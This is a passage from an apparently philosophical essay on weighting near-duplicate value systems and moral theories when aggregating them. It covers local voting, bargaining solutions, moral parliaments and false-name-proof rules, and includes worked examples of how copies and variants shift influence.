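At radius 0.04 no intervals overlap, so the items count as three separate views. At 0.3 the first two intervals overlap almost completely and those items share most of their votes, while the third interval overlaps neither. At 2 all three intervals overlap for most of their length, and at 20 they nearly coincide, so the items count as versions of one view and split the weight about equally. The item at 1 never gets half the weight, and its maximum is 0.475, at radius 0.5.

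Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights meet all five conditions in ordinary Euclidean space, with a locality distance of 2r, since balls whose centres are farther apart than that don't overlap. The same holds for an average over several radii, with a locality distance of twice the largest radius. With n items, every weight is at least 1/n², so a near-copy can't reduce an item's weight to almost nothing as it can in a Voronoi diagram.

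Calculating the weights exactly is impractical for long lists, because n balls can divide space into as many as 2ⁿ differently overlapping regions. A sampling algorithm estimates them:

1. For each item, draw k random points from the ball around it.
2. For each point, count the items within r and record 1 divided by that count.
3. Average the records for each item, then divide each average by the sum of all the averages.

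At radius 0.3 on the line, a sixth of the points around the item at 0 are close to no other item and get a value of 1. The rest are also close to the item at 0.1 and get 1/2, so the average is 0.583. The item at 0.1 has the same average, and the item at 1 has an average of 1. Dividing each average by their sum, 2.167, gives weights of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46.

Under the bound that Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove, a sample of about 610,000 points per item is enough to estimate every weight to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence when there are five items. With 100 items, the figure rises to about 415 million points per item. The bound covers the worst case, so smaller samples may be enough in practice.

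The weights depend on the number of dimensions, although the number of points doesn't. On a line, balls of radius 0.3 around 0 and 0.1 share five sixths of their length. In a space with 100 dimensions, balls with the same radius and distance between centres share only about 9 per cent of their volume, so the two items count almost as separate views. Someone who describes value systems by a list of features could therefore change the weights by adding features on which all the systems agree, without changing any distance.

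### How many views there are

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid this problem by using only the distances. Their main concern is social media, where one group can flood a feed with rewordings of the same claim. For a given radius r, they link every pair of items at most r apart. Items that are linked to each other and have all their other links in common form a class. Each class gets the same total weight, which its members divide equally. They then average the weights over all radii up to some limit.

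To see what the radius does to the 100 runs, suppose A1, A2 and A3 are 0.01 apart, B and C are 0.3 apart, and each A endpoint is at distance 1 from both B and C. Suppose also that the runs rank the three A endpoints as tied. The weights can then serve as sizes in the Borda score.

| Radius | Linked endpoints | Each A endpoint | B and C, each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | None | 1/5 | 1/5 | A side wins, 8 to 2 |
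| 0.01 to 0.3 | The A endpoints | 1/9 | 1/3 | B wins, 16.7 to 13.3 |
| 0.3 to 1 | The A endpoints; B and C | 1/6 | 1/4 | A side wins, 10 to 7.5 |
| 1 or more | All five | 1/5 | 1/5 | A side wins, 8 to 2 |

B wins only if C's weight exceeds 2/7. A single radius achieves this only if it merges the A endpoints and keeps B apart from C. Averaging over radii makes the weights change gradually, but somebody still has to choose the largest radius to include. If all radii up to 0.5 count equally, C's weight is 0.297 and B wins, but if the limit is 1, C's weight is 0.274 and the A side wins.

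Berriaud and colleagues also limit what an attacker can gain with any number of copies. Suppose all radii up to the limit α count equally, and the attacker adds variants within a distance ρ of one item on a list of n. Together, the item and its variants can then have at most the total weight that items less than α away from it (including the item itself) had before, plus 2n²ρ/α. With five endpoints, a limit of 0.5 and variants within 0.001, the extra term is 0.1. With 100 endpoints it is 40, which makes the bound useless because no weight can exceed 1. For a list of that length, the extra term falls below 1 only if the variants are closer than α/20,000. The actual gain may be far smaller than the bound.

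Mathematicians have a related way to count "effective" points. Solow and Polasky used it for biological species, under the name "effective number of species", and *The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) develops it as a general theory. It gives every point x a weight w(x) such that

Σ exp(−t · d(x, y)) w(y) = 1 for every point x, summed over all points y

where d is the distance and t sets the scale. The *magnitude* is the sum of the weights. *Parallel black-box optimization of expensive high-dimensional multimodal functions via magnitude* (2022) has an example with three points, two of them close together. At t = 0.01, the two close points have weights of about 0.25 and the third has 0.5, so there is effectively one point. At t = 10, the weights are about 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which makes two points, and at t = 10,000 there are three.

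A weighting that didn't depend on the scale would remove the need to choose a scale. *The microscopic weighting on a metric space* (2026) studies such a weighting and proves that some finite sets of points don't have one. It can also be unsuitable where it does exist. For the items at 0, 0.1 and 1, the weights approach 1/2, 0 and 1/2 as t shrinks towards zero, so the item at 0.1 gets no weight in the limit, although it is almost identical to the item at 0.

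### Distance between value systems

All of these methods require a distance chosen in advance. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice to the user. In the later paper on social media, Berriaud and colleagues add that people should choose the distance openly and agree on it, because it determines what counts as a duplicate. Tasks and texts have established measures of similarity, but value systems could be compared by their stated principles, their verdicts on particular cases, or the outcomes they would bring about, and these three comparisons can disagree.

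Consider three endpoints:

- T ranks worlds by their total welfare.
- M ranks worlds by their average welfare.
- D is a religious view on which people have a duty to bring flourishing lives into being, but may never kill one person to save others.

The stated principles of T and M differ by one word, and D has little in common with either. A program that compared the texts would probably group T and M together.

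Suppose each endpoint could determine the future of a large, empty region of space without anyone having to kill. T and D would both lead to an enormous population. M would lead to a small one with extremely good lives, because adding a person with below-average welfare lowers the average. T and D would therefore have similar outcomes, and M's would be very different from both.

How similar two views seem when their verdicts are compared depends on which cases are on the list. Suppose there are ten cases, and all three views agree on five. In three others, killing one person would save several, which T and M approve and D forbids. In the remaining two, someone could create people with good but below-average lives, which T and D approve and M opposes. T disagrees with M twice and with D three times, so T is closer to M. If there were three cases about creating people and two about killing,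 T would be closer to D. Whoever writes the list can therefore change which views count as similar by adding near-copies of a case.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer mention a similar problem with questionnaires that match voters to political parties. One could apply their weights to the cases first, but this requires a measure of distance between cases.

The choice of distance can double an endpoint's weight even though nobody's values have changed. With a radius that links only the closest pair, a distance that compares principles gives T and M 1/4 each and D 1/2, while one that compares outcomes gives T and D 1/4 each and M 1/2.

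Outcomes are probably closest to what people care about when they choose which endpoint to adopt, but they are the hardest to predict, and a small change in a view's principles can change them abruptly. Suppose a view directs all resources to whichever beings produce the most weighted welfare per unit of resources. If the break-even weight for animal welfare lies between 0.50 and 0.51, a variant that uses 0.50 may fill the world with humans, while one that uses 0.51 may fill it with animals. Judged by their principles, these variants are clearly near-duplicates.

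The assumption behind the proof by Procaccia and colleagues suggests that a suitable distance should place two endpoints close together only if no delegate cares much which of them wins. One could define the distance as the largest difference, over all delegates, between the values a delegate assigns to the two endpoints. This distance obeys the triangle inequality and makes their assumption true automatically. It would keep T and M well apart as long as some delegate cares about the size of the future population.

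But it requires delegates to quantify their preferences on a scale that can be compared across delegates, and many moral views provide neither the quantities nor a common scale. It is also sensitive to a single extreme delegate. If the delegate from one run out of 100 considers the difference between A1 and A2 to be of the highest importance, the two are far apart by this measure and count as separate views. Using the average difference would prevent this, but it could classify two endpoints as near-duplicates even when a small minority has strong reasons to distinguish them.

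## Duplicated endpoints as delegates: parliaments, lotteries and bargaining

Copying a delegate changes who is voting, whereas copying an option adds a line to every ballot. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism. Utilitarianism could have one delegate with weight 0.6, or six with weight 0.1 each who agree about every option. A rule has *splitting invariance* if replacing a delegate with several that have the same values, and whose weights add up to the original, never changes the outcome. The outcome then depends only on the total weight behind each set of values.

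Splitting invariance doesn't cover an increase in a side's share of the ballots, so a rule that satisfies it may respond when extra runs stop at an A endpoint and raise A's share.

Many rules give the same result when a view is split into duplicates, without any special provision. The weighted Borda score, for example, multiplies each view's credence by a number and sums the results. If a view with credence c contributes c · f, and it is split into duplicates with credences c′ and c″ that sum to c, the duplicates together contribute c′f + c″f = cf. The same holds for expected choiceworthiness, variance voting, and any count that weights ballots by credence. Rules fail to do this when a step treats each entry on the list as a unit, for example by picking the largest.

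### Following the favourite theory

The rule *My Favourite Theory* is to follow the moral theory in which one has the most credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in ethical egoism, the view that people should do whatever is best for themselves. If this person splits their credence in utilitarianism equally among ten variants, each gets 9 per cent and egoism becomes the favourite. The rule may then require them to do something they are 90 per cent sure is wrong, even though they are 90 per cent sure that another option is permissible.

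Anyone who uses this rule therefore needs to know when two theories count as one. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed a criterion in 2014. As Gustafsson (2022) restates it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation where they prescribe different things. This makes the rule splitting invariant in the strict sense, because identical entries always merge. But it doesn't help with near-duplicates, since the slightest chance of facing a case where two variants disagree keeps them separate.

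MacAskill's counterexample uses this weakness. Someone might have 5 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 95 per cent in prioritarianism, spread equally over 50 versions that differ in how much extra weight they give to people who are worse off. Each version then has 1.9 per cent, so under My Favourite Theory the person has to follow utilitarianism even when all 50 versions agree on a different option. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) also argues against My Favourite Theory, and Newberry and Ord cite it for the problems with this way of telling theories apart.

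Gustafsson thinks the counterexample needs a further premise. If the premise is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, it amounts to a rival rule, which can leave people worse off after a cycle of choices. If the premise is that the 50 versions belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it too. He adds that My Favourite Theory may be right to disfavour theories that contain an arbitrary number, because arbitrariness is a defect in a theory.

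I don't find the last two replies convincing. Someone can think that neighbouring versions belong together without having a way to divide all theories into groups. In the earlier chain of 101 variants with different weights for animal welfare, every neighbouring pair belongs together, but the two ends don't. And if an arbitrary number makes prioritarianism less plausible, the person in the example has presumably already taken this into account and still has 95 per cent credence in it. Dividing that credence by 50 would penalize the view a second time.

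Gustafsson himself now rejects My Favourite Theory for a reason unrelated to duplicates. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 60 per cent. They will then choose between an option that the newly favoured theory values at 5 and the other theory at 1, and an option that both value at 4. My Favourite Theory always picks the first. Whichever theory is true, credence will shift towards it 60 per cent of the time, so the expected value by that theory's own standard is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the second option would give 4. Gustafsson argues that the Borda rule and variance voting have the same kind of problem.

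The rival rule he mentions is *My Favourite Option*, which chooses whatever is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord compare the two rules in a case where Kira has to choose her dinner:

| View | Credence | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
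| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie. My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible, against 40 per cent for the pie and 30 per cent for the curry. If Kira divides the first view into two versions with 20 per cent each, the vertebrate view becomes the largest and My Favourite Theory switches to the linguine, but each dinner's total stays the same.

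My Favourite Option avoids vote-splitting only if the variants recommend the same option. In the 100 runs, each A endpoint might permit only its own adoption. The three would then split their support, and B would win, as under plurality.

### A parliament with seats by credence

The parliament Bostrom sketched in 2009 gives each theory delegates in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord develop the idea. Kira's parliament would have 100 delegates, split 40, 30, 10 and 20 among her four views. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options, and agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option.

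Newberry and Ord suggest *proportional chances voting*, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups, because every vote for an option it dislikes adds to that option's chances. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's delegates to settle on the lentil curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

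Under this rule an option's chance is simply a sum:

P(x) = total weight of the delegates who vote for x

Splitting a party of 90 utilitarian delegates into ten parties of nine doesn't change the result, because the calculation doesn't use party membership. Newberry and Ord make this point for varieties of utilitarianism that all have the same views on the choice at hand.

But Newberry and Ord don't want to leave the decision to chance, since the lottery could pick an option that almost everybody rejects. In their version, as in Bostrom's, the delegates believe a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This belief is meant to encourage compromise and to stop a bare majority from having all the power.

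This combination can bring back vote splitting when the variants favour different options. Suppose the 100 runs are the delegates and the five endpoints are the options. A2's and A3's delegates might agree to move to A1 together. But if each group cares more about the step down from its own favourite to A1 than about the difference between A1 and the other group's favourite, no exchange of votes between them benefits both. They also see no need to unite, because they believe the A side has a 60 per cent chance however it distributes its votes. If everyone votes for their favourite, B wins with 25 votes.

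Delegates who knew how the votes would really be counted would have a strong reason to unite behind A1. So the false belief that protects minorities can also stop a divided majority from protecting itself. Holding a real lottery would avoid the problem. So would asking the delegates for rankings after the negotiations and counting them with a clone-independent rule such as instant runoff, under which A1 wins.

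### Rounding, minimum seats and thresholds

Splitting invariance can also be lost when a parliament turns credences into seats. Here are three examples:

| How the parliament assigns seats | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seats, rounded | X (54%) 5, Y (46%) 5 | X as three views with 18% each: X 6, Y 4 |
| 100 seats, at least one for every listed view | X (99%) 99, Y (1%) 1 | Y as ten views with 0.1% each: X 90, Y 10 |
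| 100 seats, none for views below 5% | X (88%) 88, Y (12%) 12 | Y as three views with 4% each: X 100, Y 0 |

In the first example, each view gets the whole number of seats it is entitled to, and any remaining seats go to the views with the largest fractions left over. X is entitled to 5.4 seats and Y to 4.6, so X gets five, Y gets four, and the last seat goes to Y. After X splits, each of its three parts is entitled to 1.8 seats. The parts get one seat each and Y gets four, then the three remaining seats all go to the parts of X, giving them six in total. Splitting can also reduce a view's seats. If Y instead split into two views with 23 per cent each, both would be entitled to 2.3 seats, and Y's total would fall from five seats to four.

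Splitting a view finely enough always benefits it if there is a guaranteed minimum, but splitting can only hurt it if there is a threshold. Newberry and Ord propose neither, though someone might add a minimum to protect unpopular views or a threshold to keep out large numbers of implausible ones.

Newberry and Ord point out that it is unclear what a fraction of a delegate would be, and suggest making the parliament large enough for every view to have a whole number of delegates. This is always possible if the credences are ratios of whole numbers. In a computer model, it would be simpler to give each view one delegate and weight the delegate's vote by the view's credence.

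If each delegate takes a lot of computation to simulate and there is only room for ten, they could be drawn by lot with probabilities equal to the credences. Whether X appeared as one view or three, it would then have a 54 per cent chance of winning each seat and an expected total of 5.4 seats, though the actual number would vary between draws.

### Bargaining with credences as exponents

A parliament's result depends on how its delegates negotiate, which Newberry and Ord leave fairly open. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a mathematical model instead. The moral theories are the bargainers. Each theory i gives every option a a value uᵢ(a), and the *disagreement point* gives it a value dᵢ if the theories reach no agreement. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the option that maximizes the product of their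 gains over this point. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the solution doesn't change and the theories need no common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the credences pᵢ as exponents and maximize

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Suppose theory 1 is now listed as two identical theories with credences q and r, where q + r = p₁. They have the same values and the same disagreement point, so together they contribute

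(u₁(a) − d₁)^q × (u₁(a) − d₁)^r = (u₁(a) − d₁)^(q + r) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁

This is the same as theory 1's original contribution, so each option's product is unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence, but it concerns copied theories, not copied options. It is therefore what splitting invariance requires.

The disagreement point must also stay the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities:

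- The *anti-utopia point* gives each theory the value of its worst available option.
- The *random dictator point* is a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its credence.
- An external point might correspond to doing nothing, for example.

Dividing a theory changes none of these. In the lottery, for example, the two copies have the same favourite, which still wins with probability q + r = p₁.

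Without the exponents, the number of copies matters. Suppose two theories with equal credence divide a budget, each wants as much as possible for its own cause, and each gets nothing if they disagree. If x is the first theory's share, the product of the shares, x(1 − x), is largest at x = 1/2. If the first theory appears three times, the product becomes x³(1 − x), which is largest at x = 3/4. With the exponents, the three copies split the first theory's credence of 1/2 and get 1/6 each, so the product is x^(1/2) (1 − x)^(1/2), which is again largest at x = 1/2.

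More generally, x^p (1 − x)^(1 − p) is largest at x = p, so each theory gets a share equal to its credence. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, obtains the same proportional split from the random dictator point, but doesn't think this counts in favour of the bargaining approach. She argues that the intuition for splitting a budget is just as strong under ordinary factual uncertainty, where the bargaining approach doesn't recommend splitting.

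In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) showed that the solutions meeting all of Nash's conditions except symmetry are exactly those produced by replacing each bargainer with copies and applying Nash's symmetric solution. Symmetry requires equal treatment of bargainers in identical positions. For example, with three copies of the first bargainer and one of the second, the product x · x · x · y is largest wherever its fourth root, x^(3/4) y^(1/4), is largest, so the copies have the same effect as exponents of 3/4 and 1/4.

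The symmetric solution gives every entry the same exponent, so its result can depend on how the list is written. In the example with 100 runs, the A side's total exponent is 3/5 when its three versions are listed separately and 1/3 when they are merged. If exponents are instead proportional to the number of runs, the total is 3/5 in both cases.

Exponents don't prevent one indifferent delegate from disrupting the result. Greaves points out that the Nash solution gives almost no guidance if the person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. That theory can never gain anything, so every product is zero and all options tie. A single run out of 100 that ended up indifferent to everything would have the same effect, however small its exponent. One could remove such delegates before the bargaining, since nothing is at stake for them.

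### Copies in the moral marketplace

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the idea of dividing resources in proportion to credence. If someone has 60 per cent credence in a view that favours deworming pills for children and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens, 60 per cent of their donations should go to the pills. In what they call the *moral marketplace*, each view owns a share of the person's resources equal to its credence. The views may make deals, but if they don't, each spends its share as it likes. Splitting a view also splits its share, so the spending without deals stays the same. Two soup kitchen views with 20 per cent each still spend a total of 40 per cent on soup kitchens.

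For choices that can't be divided, each view gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the view's credence. Splitting a view doesn't affect this lottery either, since the copies' chances add up. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider a version without randomness, in which the person takes the option the lottery would be most likely to select. This version has the same weakness as Newberry and Ord's parliament if near-duplicate views choose different options.

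Duplicates can make a difference when there are gains from a deal, because Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric Nash solution, without exponents. In a note, they call this difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt unimportant for their purposes, and they don't discuss duplicates.

One of their own cases shows what can happen. Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people, and anti-natalism, which considers it wrong to create people. One view would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both prefer bed nets against malaria to that outcome. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the views value the outcome at

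Utilitarian view: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalist view: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, each gets 0. The Nash solution puts everything into bed nets, which gives each of them 3.

Now suppose that the utilitarian view appears as k copies that share its 50 per cent credence. The default is still 0 for everyone, but the utilitarian gain enters the product k times. Some of the money then moves from bed nets to fertility treatment:

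| Utilitarian copies | Share spent on fertility treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 17.1% |
| Very many | Approaches 23.1% |

At 23.1 per cent, the anti-natalist view is back at 0. The copies can take nearly all of its gains from the deal, but they can't make it worse off than it would be with no deal.

How much the copies gain also depends on how good the compromise is. In an example from Greaves, someone must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing extinction risk or to local charity. A utilitarian view and a common-sense view each assign 10 to their own favourite combination, −10 to the other's favourite, and 9 to one of the compromises. If one percentage point of probability moves from that compromise to the utilitarian favourite, the utilitarian view gains 0.01 and the common-sense view loses 0.19. It would therefore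 take at least 20 copies of the utilitarian view to move the symmetric solution away from the compromise.

Adding credences as exponents would make the marketplace invariant to splitting. One objection is that this would count credence twice, since it already determines how much property each view has. This came up in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, where one participant suggested that equal exponents were right if the default already reflected the credences. The participant later withdrew this for views with unequal credences, because such views have different numbers of delegates. If every delegate's gain enters the Nash product, each view's exponent is already proportional to its number of delegates.

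The choice of exponents can make a large difference to a small view. Suppose two views have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the possible outcomes are all pairs of non-negative values (x, y) with x² + y² ≤ 1, and the default outcome is (0.9, 0.1). The views end up with about 0.96 and 0.29 if the exponents are equal, and about 0.99 and 0.16 if the exponents are the credences. Someone who wants small views to share equally in the gains therefore has a reason to prefer equal exponents. But equal sharing requires knowing how many views there are, which is the same problem that My Favourite Theory has.

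### Variants that are hard to please

A *maximin* rule, which chooses the option that maximizes the smallest gain, also stops copies from gaining influence. In the budget example, the smaller of x and 1 − x is largest at x = 1/2, and this doesn't change if the first theory appears three times. But the rule chooses 1/2 whether the first theory has 99 per cent credence or 1 per cent.

The rule ignores copies only if they want the same thing. If three copies of one person and one other person each want money for themselves, maximin gives each of the four 1/4, so the copies together get 3/4. Endpoints that agree about how the world should go are more like the copies that support one cause. Endpoints that each care about a particular person's welfare would be more like separate claimants, even if they came from the same procedure.

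Near-duplicates cause more trouble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two theories and three options, a, b and c. The first theory values the options at 1, 0.7 and 0, and the second at 0, 0.7 and 1, so b is a good compromise. With the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution is b whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose both theories have 50 per cent, and the first is split into a part with 49 per cent and a variant with 1 per cent. The variant ranks the options in the same order but gives the compromise a value of only 0.4. Suppose also that the theories can agree on lotteries between options.

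| Rule | Two identical parts | One part values b at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash with exponents, anti-utopia point | b | b |
| Nash with exponents, random dictator point | b | 83% b, 17% a |
| Maximin, measured from the anti-utopia point | b | 77% b, 23% a |

If there is no agreement, the random dictator point gives each theory an expected 0.5. The variant would get only 0.4 from b, so it can veto b, and any agreement must include enough chance of a to keep it at 0.5 or above. Its tiny exponent doesn't weaken this veto. Maximin has a similar problem, because the variant becomes the worst-off theory.

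The variant's demands also help the rest of the first theory, which gets more of its favourite option than it would have without the variant. Somebody could therefore gain influence by adding a variant that is hard to please, even one with negligible credence. Under the anti-utopia point, the variant still gains 0.4 from the compromise, so it has no reason to refuse, and its small exponent gives its preferences little weight. This favours the anti-utopia point for lists with many near-duplicates, although a single terrible option that nobody would choose can change that point.

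### Rules that ignore extra ballots

With credences as weights, splitting doesn't change the outcome as long as someone has fixed the totals. If the totals come from counting ballots, whoever can add ballots can gain influence. Online votes have this problem when one person can open many accounts. A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by casting extra ballots.

This is a very demanding condition. Suppose there are two options, a and b, and let f(i, j) be the probability that a wins when i ballots favour a and j favour b.

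1. If extra ballots never help, a voter who prefers a can't gain by voting again, so f(i + 1, j) ≤ f(i, j) whenever i is at least 1.
2. If staying at home never helps either, one more ballot for a can't hurt a, so f(i + 1, j) ≥ f(i, j).
3. The two must therefore be equal, so the number of ballots for a doesn't matter once there is at least one. The same holds for b.
4. So whenever both options have some support, f(i, j) = f(1, 1). If the rule treats the two options alike, this is 1/2.

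A fair coin therefore decides a vote of 99 to 1, and the ballots can affect the outcome only when they are unanimous.

In 2008, Vincent Conitzer studied voting rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and under which no voter ever gains by casting extra ballots or abstaining. He showed that, for any number of options, the most responsive of these rules draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one, it wins, and otherwise a coin flip decides. All the other rules that qualify sometimes ignore the ballots and pick any option at random.

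In the example with 100 runs, the runs don't rank any pair of options unanimously, so each endpoint has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Without the 15 runs that stopped at C, all the remaining runs would rank B above C. B's chance would rise to 25 per cent and C's would fall to 15, but the A endpoints would stay at 20 per cent each, even though 60 of the 85 remaining runs support them.

The rule is also vulnerable to copied options. The A side has a 60 per cent chance of winning when its three endpoints are listed separately, but a one-third chance when they are merged into one. Drawing one ballot at random has the opposite weakness, since the A side's chance changes with extra ballots but not with copied options.

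A rule can avoid the coin by treating the options differently, for example by keeping the status quo unless every ballot favours a particular change. Extra ballots don't help under this rule either. It resembles Yudkowsky's idea of acting only where extrapolated wishes agree, though he didn't require unanimity. But the rule lets a single run that ended somewhere strange block a change that the other 99 support.

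## How many times should an endpoint count?

Splitting invariance keeps a view's total weight the same when someone divides it into identical parts, but it doesn't determine what that total should be. In the example with 100 runs, the A side's share depends on what one counts.

| What counts once | A side | B | C | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 60% | 25% | 15% | A wins, 60 to 40 |
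| Each listed endpoint | 60% | 20% | 20% | A wins, 60 to 40 |
| Each cluster | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | B wins, 66.7 to 33.3 |
| Each person, if three people supplied the runs | 40% | 38.3% | 21.7% | B wins, 60 to 40 |

C's ballots rank B above A, so A needs more than half of the total weight to beat B. Any rule that elects Condorcet winners therefore picks A in the first two rows and B in the last two. The first two rows give A the same share only because three of the five endpoints happen to be A endpoints.

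Calculating the last row requires knowing who supplied each run, which the ballots don't show. Suppose Rosa supplied 60 runs, of which 54 stopped on the A side, three at B and three at C. Imran supplied 20, which split 4, 14 and 2, and Kate supplied 20, which split 2, 8 and 10. The totals are still 60, 25 and 15. If each person has a third of the vote and divides it in proportion to their own runs, A gets 40 per cent, the average of 90, 20 and 10 per cent.

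Any argument below without a named source is new and doesn't come from the literature.

### Four ways of counting

If a person's values are whatever they would hold after reflection, and reflection can end in several places, then how often it ends in each place seems to be part of the answer, as in Yudkowsky's idea of spread. The best argument for counting runs is that a view that turns up on 60 of 100 runs, with different books in different orders, doesn't depend on any one book. Another is that more runs make the shares more accurate without changing what they measure. A share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 independent runs, and about half a point with 10,000.

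How often an endpoint appears depends on how the runs were sampled. If the books in those runs come from a library where half the philosophy is Stoic, Stoic endpoints will be common. Choosing a library amounts to choosing a probability distribution over possible lives, and that choice is about as hard to justify as the choice of a measure on options.

Someone who thinks that frequencies are better evidence about the library than about the views can count each distinct view once. An argument found in only one run in a hundred may still be the best one, just as a proof is no worse because few people would have found it. This reasoning assumes that what is valuable doesn't depend on the procedure. On the view Carlsmith describes, where the procedure determines what is valuable, a rare endpoint is just one that reflection seldom reaches.

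Counting views also makes the result depend on the number of runs. Suppose that, besides A, B and C, there are twenty rare views, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of turning up on any run. A hundred runs will produce about eight of them on average, and a thousand will produce nearly all. A's share then falls from about 1/11 to 1/23, although nobody has learned anything that counts against A. Somebody also has to decide when two endpoints are the same view, which was the difficulty with My Favourite Theory.

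Sharing weight by similarity, as local voting does, avoids that yes-or-no decision, so small changes in position have small effects. This is its main advantage over counting views. The result still depends on how long one searches, and it can change with the choice of distance and scale.

The remaining answer is to fix the weights before anyone runs anything. A person has a say because the question is partly about their values, and a moral view has a say because somebody has some credence in it. Reflection works out what they would use that say for, and it would be odd if reflecting more often earned them a larger one. If source s has weight W(s), and n(s, e) of its n(s) runs stop at endpoint e, the endpoint's weight is

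w(e) = Σ W(s) · n(s, e) / n(s), summed over all sources s

All the runs from one source split that source's share of the weight, so adding runs only improves the estimate of how to divide it. The sources might be people with equal weights or moral views weighted by credence.

This answer needs a list of sources, and deciding who belongs on it is a moral choice. Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition counts existing humans, but others might want to include future people or animals. This answer also gives the same total to someone whose runs all agree and someone whose runs scatter across ten views. One could add a bonus for clear preferences, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal, but then a person's total would again depend on how the runs turned out.

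### Four test cases

The four answers can be compared on cases where it is fairly clear what ought to happen.

| Case | Count runs | Count distinct views | Share by similarity | Fix weight by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone repeats one run exactly | Fails unless repeats are removed | Passes | Passes | Limits the damage to one source's share |
| One person supplies many runs | Fails | Passes only if the runs agree | Passes only if the runs agree | Passes |
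| Many people come to agree | Passes if each supplies equally many runs | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Someone writes variants to gain influence | Fails if they can also add runs | Fails unless the variants are merged | Stops close copies only | Passes if nobody can add sources |

A run with the same start, books and random seed will end in the same place every time, so repeating it provides no information. Counting runs still works in this case if we count only independent draws. Independence is easy to check for exact repeats and harder to check for two runs that differ in a single book.

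Fixing the weight by source doesn't remove the problem entirely either. If somebody repeats one of Rosa's three B runs sixty times, B's share of her runs rises from 5 to 52.5 per cent, and B's share of the whole vote rises from 38.3 to 54.2 per cent. Rosa still controls only a third of the vote, but the repeats have changed how that third is divided. The formula above therefore needs independent runs within each source, drawn by a method fixed in advance.

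When one person supplies many runs, counting runs gives that person many votes. Counting views, or sharing weight among similar endpoints, prevents this if the runs all reach the same view, because that view then counts about once. It doesn't help if the runs reach different views. If Rosa's 60 runs also reached ten views that nobody else's runs reached, she would have added ten views to the count.

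Merging identical endpoints does harm when they come from different people. Suppose a list has 41 endpoints, 40 of them identical. If 41 people supplied one endpoint each, the 40 who agree should have 40/41 of the vote, or about 98 per cent. If one person supplied the 40 identical endpoints and another supplied the remaining one, each should have half. Merging the 40 endpoints takes 39 votes away from people in the first case, and leaving them separate gives one person 40 votes in the second. Since the list is the same in both cases, a rule can't get both right without using information about where the endpoints came from, however it measures similarity.

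If forty people agree because they all read the same book, whether they should count as forty depends on what the votes are for. If there is an independent truth about value and each person's endpoint is evidence about it, the forty provide little more evidence than one person. But if a vote represents a person's claim to a say, shared influences don't reduce it, just as forty citizens who read the same newspaper still have forty votes. The test case assumes that votes are claims, and someone who takes them to be evidence could reasonably accept some discounting.

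Discounting similar endpoints protects well against close copies written to gain influence, but poorly against someone who knows the scale at which similarity is measured. Under local voting with radius r, that person could write ten versions of A, space them slightly more than 2r apart, and get ten full shares. If B and C have one full share each, the versions of A would hold ten twelfths of the weight, or 83 per cent.

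If each source has a fixed weight, the ten versions would only divide the weight A's supporters already had, so an attacker would have to add sources instead. Inventing a person is harder than inventing a variant, but online votes show that it can be done, and it would be easy if an extrapolation procedure accepted copies of people as separate sources. Credences are easier to inflate than a register of people, because someone asked for their credence in each of fifty versions of a view may give every version a little, and the total may exceed what they would have given the view as a whole.

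So the answer that does best is a combination: fixed weights between sources, and a count of independent runs within each source.

### Weighting near-duplicate climate models

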